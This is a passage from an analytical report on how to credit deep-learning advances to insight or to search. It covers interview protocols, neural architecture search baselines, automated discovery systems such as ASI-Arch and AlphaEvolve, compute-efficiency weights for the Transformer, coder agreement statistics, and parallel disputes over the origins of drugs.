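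Interviews are still useful. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often report what they were paying attention to and what they intended, but objected to reports of what caused a choice. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can describe their thoughts fairly well while they work on a problem, and less well afterwards. The researcher with the rescaling trick may not know why rescaling occurred to her, but she probably knows whether she ran two versions or twenty. For the same reason, Jones's memory that the model improved when the team removed parts is better evidence than his later opinion about what sort of breakthrough it was.

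### An interview protocol

Nobody seems to have published an interview protocol for this purpose. In the one below, the interviewer asks about events first and causes last, then compares the answers with whatever records survive.

1. Interview at least two people separately for each innovation, including someone who ran the experiments. Try to include someone who doubted the idea.
2. Have one person collect the logs, proposals and messages while another conducts the interviews without seeing them. Otherwise the interviewer may steer people towards the documented answer.
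3. Ask what happened, in order, before asking why. "What did you run first?" is a better opening than "What was your insight?"
4. Ask for dated predictions: "What did you expect this run to show, how confident were you, and where did you write it down?" Mark a prediction that nobody wrote down as *recalled*.
5. Ask which candidates the team rejected, including those it never ran. Then ask for the number of trials as a range, with repeats, crashed runs and changes of scale counted separately.
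6. Ask what the researcher would have tried next if the winning run had failed. Another version of the same idea suggests that a reason was guiding the work, while an unrelated change suggests a broader search. This answer is hypothetical, so give it less weight than a written plan.
7. Only now ask why the method works, and whether the researcher believed this at the time. Record the two answers separately.
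8. Check every answer against the logs and publish the differences. If people recall 12 trials where the logs contain 40, treat the other recalled counts as likely to be too low. Don't assume the logs are complete either, because they rarely include ideas that someone dismissed in conversation.

For the Transformer, the most useful questions would be narrow. Parmar could estimate how many variants "countless" meant, and Jones could list the parts the team removed and how much worse he expected the model to perform without each one. Uszkoreit could describe what he would have tried next if attention alone had performed worse than the LSTM. If Google still has the 2017 experiment logs, someone could check at least the first two answers.

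## Searches in which every trial was recorded

A program that runs its own trials can save every candidate, every score and the rule for choosing the winner, so the record of failures doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Automated search is therefore a useful test of what trials can achieve without a person thinking between them. People still decide what the program may try and how it scores the results, and those decisions matter a great deal.

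### Random search against elaborate methods

Neural architecture search, the automated approach that Olah weighed against deliberate design, has three parts: a *search space* (the network layouts the program may consider), a method for choosing layouts from it, and a way to score them. By 2019, researchers had published many elaborate methods for choosing layouts, some based on reinforcement learning and others on evolutionary algorithms. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, with choosing layouts at random.

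Li and Talwalkar used the DARTS search space on two standard tests, predicting text from the Penn Treebank and classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For the text test, a layout has eight nodes, each of which takes its input from one earlier node and applies one of four simple functions. This allows about 2.6 billion layouts. Their program picked the connections and functions at random, trained many layouts briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. They also tried a less compute-intensive version in which all the layouts share one set of parameters, so the program can score thousands of them without training each one.

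| Method | Text (perplexity, lower is better) | Images (error) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Random, brief training first | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random, shared parameters | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random, as tested by the DARTS team | 59.4 | 3.29% |

Random search had looked much worse in the DARTS team's comparison largely because the team tried only eight random layouts on the text test. Li and Talwalkar's program tried over 300 with about as much compute as DARTS used. Since 300 draws from 2.6 billion possible layouts were enough to roughly match ENAS, perhaps one layout in a few hundred is as good as the one ENAS found.

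The small differences in the table deserve little weight. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-parameter search on text with different random seeds, it scored 56.5 instead of 55.5, worse than DARTS's score. A hand-designed LSTM variant scored 54.4, better than any of the automated results.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent architecture-search papers from major conferences and found that none provided everything needed to repeat the search exactly. Automation makes a complete record possible, but researchers still have to keep and publish it.

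### Credit for the search space

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets with an even weaker baseline, the average random layout rather than the best one. For each method, they drew eight layouts at random from its search space, ran the method eight times, and trained both sets of layouts with the same recipe.

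Across the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched layouts were on average 0.14% more accurate than the random ones, and in 13 combinations they were less accurate. On CIFAR-10, search improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points, while changing the training recipe changed it by more than three.

Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random layouts from the DARTS space. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03%. A search that found the best of these layouts would therefore have gained about half a point over the average one. Some of that gain would be luck, because retraining a layout with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average.

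Most of the credit for a 97% network should therefore go to the people who designed the search space and the training recipe. They raised $p$ in the hit-rate formula by excluding bad layouts before anyone counted a trial. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations with less efficient ones, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, probably because the hand-designed structure around the operations stayed the same.

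The designers may have arrived at a good space through years of trial and error rather than insight. Yang and colleagues found that none of the methods' inventors reported how long they had spent tuning settings. A coder should treat the search space as a separate item and record its origin and breadth. The result also comes from narrow spaces where nearly every design works, so it is weak evidence of how random search would do in a space where good designs are rare.

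Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how much more compute random search would need to match a new method. This is another form of the "experiments saved" measure. It is a good measure of what a clever search method adds, but not of what the search space contributed, because both searches use the same space.

### Swish and SiLU

The curve inside SwiGLU provides a rare case in which people reached the same formula by reasoning and by automated search. Swish multiplies a number by a smooth switch that runs from 0 to 1:

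$$\text{Swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found Swish with a program that assembled formulas from simple mathematical functions and tested them in networks. The survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function found by an automated search.

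With $\beta = 1$, the same formula was already called SiLU. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) started from two existing methods. Dropout multiplies a number by 0 or 1 at random, and ReLU, the standard activation function, multiplies it by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel combined the two by keeping $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$, the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $x$, and otherwise replacing it with 0. The average result is $x\Phi(x)$, which they named GELU.

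Since $\sigma(1.702x)$ is close to $\Phi(x)$, Swish with $\beta = 1.702$ is almost the same as GELU. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried $x\sigma(x)$, which is Swish with $\beta = 1$, and found it worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. In February 2017, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* derived the same formula from work on Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network. Ramachandran and colleagues posted their Swish paper that October.

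Since a search did find SiLU, the counterfactual answer should favour search unless the program's trials far exceeded the coder's budget. But the formula is short, and the search team had chosen the ingredients, including $\sigma$ and multiplication, so this result doesn't suggest that a similar program could have found FlashAttention.

The reverse is also true, since people found SiLU without an automated search. If either the idea or the search would have been enough alone, removing just one of them loses nothing. Assigning credit by what would be lost therefore gives neither any credit, even though the formula was discovered. The Shapley value gives each of them half, because it averages over the two orders in which they could be added, and only the first one added contributes anything.

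The label also depends on which paper the coder reads. Under the coding sheet, a coder who read the October paper would probably label the formula *search-driven*, because no reasoning about mechanism prompted this particular candidate. A coder who read the February paper would probably label it *mixed*, scoring it well on origin and poorly on the counterfactual. The rule of recording the earliest paper favours *mixed*, but sources disagree about which paper that is. The survey credits the February paper, whereas the documentation for *torch.nn.SiLU* in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, says the GELU paper coined the name. Hendrycks and Gimpel were still revising the GELU paper in 2023, so a coder should check what the 2016 version contained.

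### ASI-Arch and the origins of its designs

Later systems replaced the fixed list of ingredients with a language model that can propose any change it can write as code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ASI-Arch. The paper was first titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery".

ASI-Arch searches for improvements to DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, whose computation grows more slowly with text length than that of ordinary attention. In each cycle, a language model proposes a new design, explains the reason for it and writes the code. Other parts of the system train the network, repair crashed runs and write an analysis of the result, which the model can use in later cycles. The score gives equal weight to the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks and a language model's rating of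 the design.

| Parameters in the test model | Designs tested | Designs that passed | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 | Beat DeltaNet on the scores |
| 340 million | about 150 | 105 | "State of the art" in the team's own comparison |
| 1.3 billion | 5 | 5 | Beat DeltaNet's average accuracy |

The hit rate is 76% if beating DeltaNet in a small model counts as a hit. It is 5.9% if the design also has to be among the 105, although most of the 1,350 never got a larger test. The 76% is also too generous because the model usually started from a design that was already among the ten best, so a useless change could still beat DeltaNet because of earlier improvements. It would be fairer to compare each design with its parent.

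Even a complete log of trials can undercount proposals. ASI-Arch's 1,773 experiments exclude designs it rejected before training because they resembled earlier ones or contained errors. In a later test of 120 attempts with a newer language model, 37.4% produced a usable result.

The gains persisted at 1.3 billion parameters but were modest. Across 14 accuracy tests, the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests used to guide the search and 0.29 on new ones. Some of the drop may come from selecting designs that happened to do well on the original tests. But Mamba2, which this search didn't select, also did worse relative to DeltaNet on the new tests, so those tests may suit DeltaNet better.

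Xu and colleagues then made a classification similar to this report's by prompting a language model to label the origin of every component in every design. "Cognition" meant knowledge from a collection of about 100 papers by human researchers, "experience" meant lessons from the system's own experiments, and "originality" meant a new idea from the model.

| | Human literature | Own experiments | Originality |
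|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 designs | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| The 105 best | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| The rest | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that human knowledge was essential and that the best designs relied more on what the system had learned from experiments. Their "experience" category corresponds closely to the credit *learned during the search*. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for human researchers. If the labels are right, more than a third of the ideas are neither pure insight nor pure search.

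The labels are the weak point. In discussing them, Xu and colleagues don't compare the language model's choices with those of human coders, and a component can easily have two origins, for instance when an experiment shows that an idea from a paper is worth reviving. The "originality" label is especially doubtful because the models that proposed the designs had learned from an enormous amount of text, so an idea they remembered from a paper outside the collection could look original. The 51.7% is therefore better read as the share that the labeller traced to that small collection than as the total contribution of human knowledge.

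ASI-Arch also put three entries from that library into the model's instructions for each cycle, so a large literature share partly reflects how its developers built the system. The rise from 37.7% to 44.8% for experience is more informative because both groups of designs came from the same system. Without a controlled test, this rise is only a correlation. It could be misleading if later designs both drew more on past experiments and won more often, but that is less likely because the number of winners grew at a nearly steady rate throughout the run.

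### Removing knowledge from the search

A stronger test is to run the same search with and without a source of knowledge. Xu and colleagues only replaced their human-curated library with one compiled by an AI system. After 120 results, the best score was 2.550 with the new library and 2.516 with the old one. Two runs of the original setup differed by more (2.516 and 2.431), so the choice of curator made no clear difference. Because both searches used a library, the comparison doesn't show whether the literature itself made a difference.

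AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has inspired several experiments of the stronger kind. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, asks a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. DeepEvolve adds a step in which the system first researches the literature. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), its developers ran it with and without that step:

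| Task | Starting score | Best without literature | Best with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Packing circles into a shape | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

The literature made the gain four times as large for molecules. For circle packing, the search without the literature achieved about 90% of the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the developers' description of that gain as marginal. The value of outside knowledge evidently varies a lot between tasks, even with the same search program. The searches without the literature also had some outside knowledge, because the language model already contained a good deal of information about both subjects.

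*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system tested on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems. Its developers removed parts of the search procedure while keeping the language model. On one circle-packing problem, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. On a harder problem with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score, by 2.93956 to 2.93794. The procedure for choosing which programs to alter can therefore save many trials, unlike most of the methods that Yang and colleagues examined. However, these are geometry problems with exact scores, and a noisy training run is harder to optimise.

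Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison on neural networks, giving ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system in the style of AlphaEvolve, the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch lowered the loss by 6.4% and OpenEvolve by 0.9%. ASI-Arch had a library of papers and tools built for this task, so much of its advantage could come from knowledge its developers supplied.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

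In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy reported an automated search much closer to everyday work on training. He gave an AI coding agent his own code for training a small language model and let it experiment for two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, a hit rate of 2.9%.

The gains transferred to a larger model, at least over a small range of sizes. The agent had worked on a 12-layer network. When Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer one, the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. If compute is measured in chip time, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.12, or an average of about 0.6% per change. Fortune points out that the larger model was still fairly small, so this run doesn't show whether the changes would help in a model thousands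 of times bigger.

The successful transfer makes it unlikely that all 20 changes were flukes, but it doesn't show that each one helped. A few good changes could account for the whole 11%. Finding out which changes helped would require more runs, each leaving out one change. Garry's List gives different numbers for a run by Karpathy on the same project, with 29 changes kept from 276 experiments, or 10.5%. This may have been a separate run or an earlier stage of the same one. A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing what a change had to do to be kept.

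Several of the 20 changes appear to correct mistakes that an expert would have recognised. One component lacked a multiplier, which spread the network's attention too widely. Another had no *regularization*, a standard restraint on how large the parameters can grow. The agent also adjusted ordinary settings of the AdamW optimiser, which people normally find by trying values. A coder would therefore have to classify the changes one by one.

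A system like ASI-Arch records its reason for each change before the training run starts, so coders can date the reason exactly, which is rarely possible with a human researcher. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any change, so a logged reason doesn't prove that it led to the change. It would be more useful to ask the system to predict each change's effect before the run. Coders could then check whether candidates with confident predictions succeeded more often than the others.

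*How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* warns that this wasn't a controlled study. It lacked a comparison with random search, like the one Li and Talwalkar made in 2019. The agent's knowledge would deserve little credit if 700 random changes to the same settings had produced 15 improvements, and a great deal if they had produced none.

### Knowledge that the trial log leaves out

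Some of the most important work happens before the first trial. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out how to specify their problems. They had to discover constraints they had never written down and scoring rules that would lead the program to valid solutions. Someone reading a log that starts with the final specification would credit the program with everything that followed. The log of Karpathy's run has a similar gap, because it leaves out the experiments behind his code, which was already well tuned.

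The language model's knowledge is harder to account for, because nobody can list what it has learned from millions of papers and programs, whereas a coder can read the whole DARTS search space. When the model proposes a multiplier for an attention layer, the log would contain the same line of code whether the proposal came from reasoning about the network, recalling someone else's fix or guessing.

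Running three searches with the same budget would separate some of these contributions. One would make random changes, one would use a language model without access to the literature, and one would use the same model with access. Coders could calculate each search's hit rate from all its trials, including the failures, and put those rates into the formula.

For a historical innovation, the language model's training data would also have to exclude the answer. To test the Transformer, someone could train a model only on text from before 2017, give it the LSTM translation systems of that time and count how many trials it needed to reach a network that used attention without recurrence. With the budget of 1,000 runs used earlier, success in fewer than 100 runs would lower the Transformer's counterfactual score to 0 and leave its classification as *mixed*. If the search typically needed more than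 10,000 runs, the score would rise to 1 and the classification would change to *insight-driven*.

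## How far the share moves when the choices change

To report a share, coders must give each labelled innovation a weight. Equal weights are easy to apply, but a new learning-rate schedule then counts as much as the Transformer. For language models, the most useful measured weights probably come from Gundlach and colleagues, and with those weights the share depends mostly on the label given to one innovation.

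### Where the weights come from

Gundlach and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the ablations, they took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Normalizing before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimizer reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler method, rotary position encodings by 1.44 compared with the original sinusoidal encodings, and SwiGLU by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule altered it by less than 5%.

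In the scaling runs, they trained whole designs at many sizes. They compared an LSTM, a modern Transformer and a "Retro Transformer", in which they put four components back to roughly their 2017 versions. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the removable loss for a modern Transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

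The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the Retro Transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage over the LSTM. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, which suggests that the combined benefit of the four later changes is about the same at any scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule reduces it by another factor of 3.7, because it replaced a 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues that put too much of any extra compute into bigger models and too little into more text. The 3.7 comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the Chinchilla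 formula is correct and that developers had been following the Kaplan recipe, which is unclear for many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a similar figure of 2 to 4 for the same change.

Everything else contributes a further factor of 2.6, which is about 2 from mixture-of-experts multiplied by about 1.3 from the four smaller changes combined.

### From three gains to a share

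The three gains multiply to about 3,360. Crediting each gain with the amount it adds to efficiency gives absurd results, because the shares depend on the order in which the gains are applied. In historical order, the Transformer raises efficiency from 1 to 352, Chinchilla raises it to about 1,300, and everything else raises it to the full total. The Transformer then gets 10% of the increase and everything else gets 62%. In the reverse order, the Transformer gets more than 99%.

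Logarithms remove this dependence on order. They also give every halving of the compute bill the same credit, whether it comes early or late.

| Item | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |

With only two labels, there are eight ways to code the three items. These are the insight-driven shares they produce:

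| Chinchilla | Everything else | If the Transformer is insight-driven | If the Transformer is search-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | Insight | 100% | 28% |
| Insight | Search | 88% | 16% |
| Search | Insight | 84% | 12% |
| Search | Search | 72% | 0% |

The share is at least 72% or at most 28%, depending only on the Transformer's label. Two people who agreed on that label but disagreed on all the others would get shares at most 28 points apart. A different gain for the Transformer would change these numbers, but the share would still be above or below half depending only on its label, as long as the gain were greater than $3.7 \times 2.6$, or 9.6.

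The labels in the coding sheet are less clear-cut, with Chinchilla as a *measurement* and the Transformer as *mixed*. If $t$ is the fraction of the Transformer's credit that belongs to insight, and $r$ is the same fraction for everything else, the insight-driven share is $72t + 12r$ percent. Splitting the Transformer's credit evenly gives a share between 36% and 48%, depending on $r$. But nobody has measured $t$, and the hit rates needed to calculate it are probably lost along with the failed experiments.

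SwiGLU's label is unusually easy to assign but barely affects the result. Gundlach and colleagues divide the small changes' combined gain in proportion to the logarithm of each change's separate gain, which gives SwiGLU about 0.4% of the total. The Transformer's label is much less certain and carries 180 times as much weight.

### Why the Transformer counts for 72%, 20% or 3%

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the Transformer a much smaller weight. Ho and colleagues collected published test results for about 230 language models instead of training matched designs. They fitted one formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and year, then added a term for whether it was a Transformer. Being a Transformer lowered the removable loss by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7).

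They estimated the total algorithmic gain at a factor of 22,000, so the Transformer's share of the logarithm is about 20%. The share is 12% at the low end of the interval for the Transformer's gain and 38% at the high end, without allowing for uncertainty in the total.

Most of the gap between 72% and 20% comes from the estimate of the Transformer's gain. If we keep Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 352 but divide by the logarithm of 22,000, the share falls only to 59%. Replacing 352 with 7.2 then lowers it to 20%.

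The two estimates treat compute scale differently. Ho and colleagues' formula gives every Transformer the same percentage reduction in loss, so the Transformer's gain hardly depends on scale, rising only from 6.6 at $10^{22}$ operations to 7.2 at $10^{25}$. Gundlach and colleagues allowed each design its own exponent and got a gain of 352 at about $10^{22}$. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time. These predicted the published results about equally well, so we can't use those results to determine which assumption is right.

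The reference model differs too. Gundlach and colleagues compare the Transformer with one plain LSTM of a kind that existed in 2012. Ho and colleagues compare it with all the other designs in their collection, which kept improving. Their formula attributes improvements shared by every design to the passage of time, probably including some of the difference between an early Transformer and a 2012 LSTM.

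Ho and colleagues estimate 7.2 for the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 77 at 2017 compute levels. The papers look closer than they are because Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60. Ho and colleagues were quoting a result of 61 from Hernandez and Brown, who had compared a Transformer with a 2014 translation model on a single test.

I would trust the experiments more for a single innovation. Ho and colleagues recommend this too, saying their own method can't reliably measure the significance of specific innovations. But the experiments give 352 only after a very long extrapolation. At about $10^{15}$ operations, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was only a factor of 7.9, of which the switch to an early Transformer supplied a factor of about 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied 7.9 by rough figures from other papers: 2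 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. This gives a total of about 76, of which the Transformer's share is 41% and data's is 25%. No single label determines whether the overall share is above or below half.

| Weighting | Transformer's weight |
|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 72% |
| The same gain, with Ho and colleagues' total | 59% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale, with data and tokenizers | 41% |
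| Ho and colleagues | 20% |
| One item among the 36 that Barnett lists | 3% |

Each percentage is also how far the insight-driven share would move if someone changed the Transformer's label from search to insight.

Choosing a later starting point can remove the Transformer from the calculation. Measuring progress from an early Transformer that followed the Kaplan recipe leaves only the factors of 3.7 and 2.6 to divide, and Chinchilla gets 58%. Measuring from a well-scaled early Transformer leaves only the 2.6, and mixture-of-experts gets about 73%. The deciding item changes from the Transformer to Chinchilla to mixture-of-experts, although how researchers found each one stays the same.

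Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

These percentages are shares of algorithmic progress, which is only part of the improvement in language models. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement on their tests between algorithms and the scaling of models and data, and attributed 5% to 40% of it to algorithms. So even if every algorithmic gain were insight-driven, insight would account for at most 40% of the improvement on those tests. Without a stated denominator, a reader could easily mistake "70% insight-driven" for a share of all improvement.

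### When the gains overlap

The four changes that distinguish the modern Transformer from the Retro one produced a combined gain of 1.33, less than the 3.55 predicted from their separate gains. The same was true of the whole change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, which produced a gain of 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7.

This affects the weights, because a coder who used the separate gains would give those four changes a logarithm of 1.27 instead of 0.29. In the 2023 calculation, "everything else" would then rise from 12% to 21%, and the Transformer would fall from 72% to 64%.

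Gundlach and colleagues correct for the overlap by shrinking all four gains in proportion until they match the combined result. This shortcut is sensible, but it assumes every change overlaps with the others to the same degree. Perhaps better normalization and better position encodings solve the same problem while SwiGLU solves a different one, in which case SwiGLU should get a larger share of the credit. Shapley values would settle this if someone trained all 16 combinations of the four changes, each with its own learning rate. That seems feasible, since all of their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

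The size of the overlap is also uncertain. The 1.33 comes from lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted through many runs. When they instead read the compute from individual training curves, the four changes together gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The evidence that these gains overlap is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests.

Other interactions make it hard to attribute a gain to a single innovation. The Adam optimiser helps Transformers, but most leading LSTMs used other methods, so much of Adam's value may depend on the invention of the Transformer. A coder who labels one insight-driven and the other search-driven has to decide which category gets the gain that requires both.

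### How firm the 72% is

The largest scaling run used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the gain when extrapolated that far.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss they had measured at $10^{16}$ operations. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the other two factors stay the same, the Transformer's share ranges only from 63% to 78%. The share varies much less than the total because it is calculated with logarithms.

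They also tried changing the exponent without keeping the curve fixed at a measured point. The total then ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, and at the low end the Transformer's share would be about 20%. I wouldn't give that range much weight, because it is inconsistent with the losses they measured.

Errors in the experiments could push the result either way:

- Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both, checked that a second LSTM layer didn't help, and dropped a standard LSTM setting that did harm. But better LSTM settings might still exist, and they would shrink the Transformer's gain.
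- The models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Transformers probably have a bigger advantage on long texts, so this may understate their gain.

Data is the biggest omission from the 3,360 figure. To bring the Transformer's share below half, the missing gains would have to multiply to about 37. The 12-fold data gain that Patel and Han found in small models wouldn't be enough by itself. But better data might also change the exponents, and then it couldn't be treated as just another factor.

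### When two coders disagree

So far each item has had a label that everyone accepts, but in practice two coders will disagree. The simplest measure of agreement, the percentage of items they label the same way, can be misleadingly high because some matches happen by chance. Two people who labelled innovations by tossing coins would agree on about half.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

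$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two coders label 40 innovations, and each calls 20 insight-driven and 20 search-driven:

| | Coder B: insight | Coder B: search |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: insight** | 15 | 5 |
| **Coder A: search** | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%. By chance they would both say "insight" a quarter of the time and both say "search" another quarter, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.5. Kappa is $(0.75-0.5)/(1-0.5)$, or only 0.5. With 40 items, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.8.

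Both coders would report an insight-driven share of 50%, even though they disagree on ten cases. The share would fall to 37.5% if a third person settled all ten as search-driven, and rise to 62.5% if that person settled them all as insight-driven.

Higher agreement can even come with a lower kappa. Suppose two coders each call four of the 40 innovations insight-driven but have only one of those in common. They agree on 34 items, or 85%. But coders who each label 90% of items search-driven would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is about 0.17, which is weak evidence that they can recognise an insight-driven innovation.

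Kappa also weights every item equally. Two coders could agree on 35 of 36 items, with a kappa of about 0.94, and still report very different shares if the item they disagreed on was the Transformer. The total weight of the disputed items is therefore worth publishing too.

### Recoding the origins of drugs

Drug researchers have had a similar dispute. In *target-based* discovery, they hypothesize that a particular target, such as a protein, matters in a disease and look for something that acts on it. In *phenotypic screening*, they test many compounds on cells or animals and keep those with a useful effect, without needing to know how they work. This distinction is fairly close to the one between insight and search.

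Swinney and Anthony (2011) studied 75 "first-in-class" drugs (drugs that work in a new way) approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1999 and 2008. They credited 28 to phenotypic screening and 17 to target-based discovery, even though the industry had been concentrating on targets. Another 25 were biologics, such as antibodies, which they counted separately, and five had other origins. Such counts are easily garbled. *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*, a set of Italian lecture slides, reproduces their list, but a summary slide labels the 17 target-based drugs as biologics found by phenotypic screening.

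Three years later, Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann reported nearly the opposite in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014). They credited 78 of 113 drugs to target-based approaches and only eight to phenotypic screening. They used a different sample and different definitions, and extended the period to 2013.

**Sample.** For the years both studies cover, Eder and colleagues list 67 drugs, compared with Swinney and Anthony's 75. Their list omits five of Swinney and Anthony's 28 phenotypic drugs, including the antibiotic linezolid. Eder and colleagues counted only the first approved drug for each target, which may explain some of the omissions.

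**Definitions.** Eder and colleagues reserved the label "phenotypic" for drugs found by testing large numbers of mostly random compounds. They created a new category, "chemocentric", for drugs that began with a compound whose effects were already known. Of the 23 phenotypic drugs that remain, only sirolimus and daptomycin kept that label. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is chemocentric because it derives from a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Over the whole period, 25 of the 33 drugs found without a target were classified as chemocentric.

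The second study also counted biologics as target-based, on the grounds that their developers usually start from a hypothesis too. This made the biggest difference. The target-based share rose 46 points, from 23% in the first study to 69% in the second. Applying the new rule for biologics to the old data raises the share by 33 points, and removing it from the new data lowers the share by 29. The rule therefore explains 29 to 33 of the 46 points, depending on whether the rule or the data is changed first.

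Eder and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the five extra years their study covers, when most new first-in-class drugs were target-based. A first-in-class drug took a median of 22 years from the first relevant publication to approval, and many of the tools for target-based discovery matured only between 1985 and 2000. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay and seen no strong sign of it. Eder and colleagues' argument seems plausible to me, but their yearly counts show no statistically significant trend towards either approach. Under their narrow definition, phenotypic screening's share rose from three of 67 drugs up to 2008 to five of 46 afterwards.

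The share also depends on whether the sample is restricted to first-in-class drugs. Swinney and Anthony counted "follower" drugs too, which work in the same way as earlier ones, and found 83 target-based and 30 phenotypic. Phenotypic screening leads 28 to 17 among first-in-class drugs, but target-based discovery leads 100 to 58 when followers are included. A list of deep learning innovations could change in the same way if it included every later variant of a successful method.

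Even with a perfect count of target-based drugs, the share due to insight would depend on what the coder counts as insight. Of the 45 target-based drugs that weren't biologics, 21 came from screening, 18 from known compounds, and six from rational design. In most of the screening projects, researchers used a hypothesis to choose the target, and then a machine tested a large library of compounds against it. This is the "family" case on the coding sheet. A coder who looks at the hypothesis would credit insight with all 45, while one who looks at how researchers found the molecule might credit it with six.

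### Counting the research behind technologies

Two studies from the 1960s differed even more. In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense identified 710 research "events" that had contributed to weapons systems. Sherwin and Isenson reported in 1967 that nearly 95% had come from a recognised defence need and only 0.3% from undirected science, meaning research to expand knowledge without an assigned problem. The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected science, then commissioned a study called TRACES, which classified about 70% of its events as "non-mission" research.

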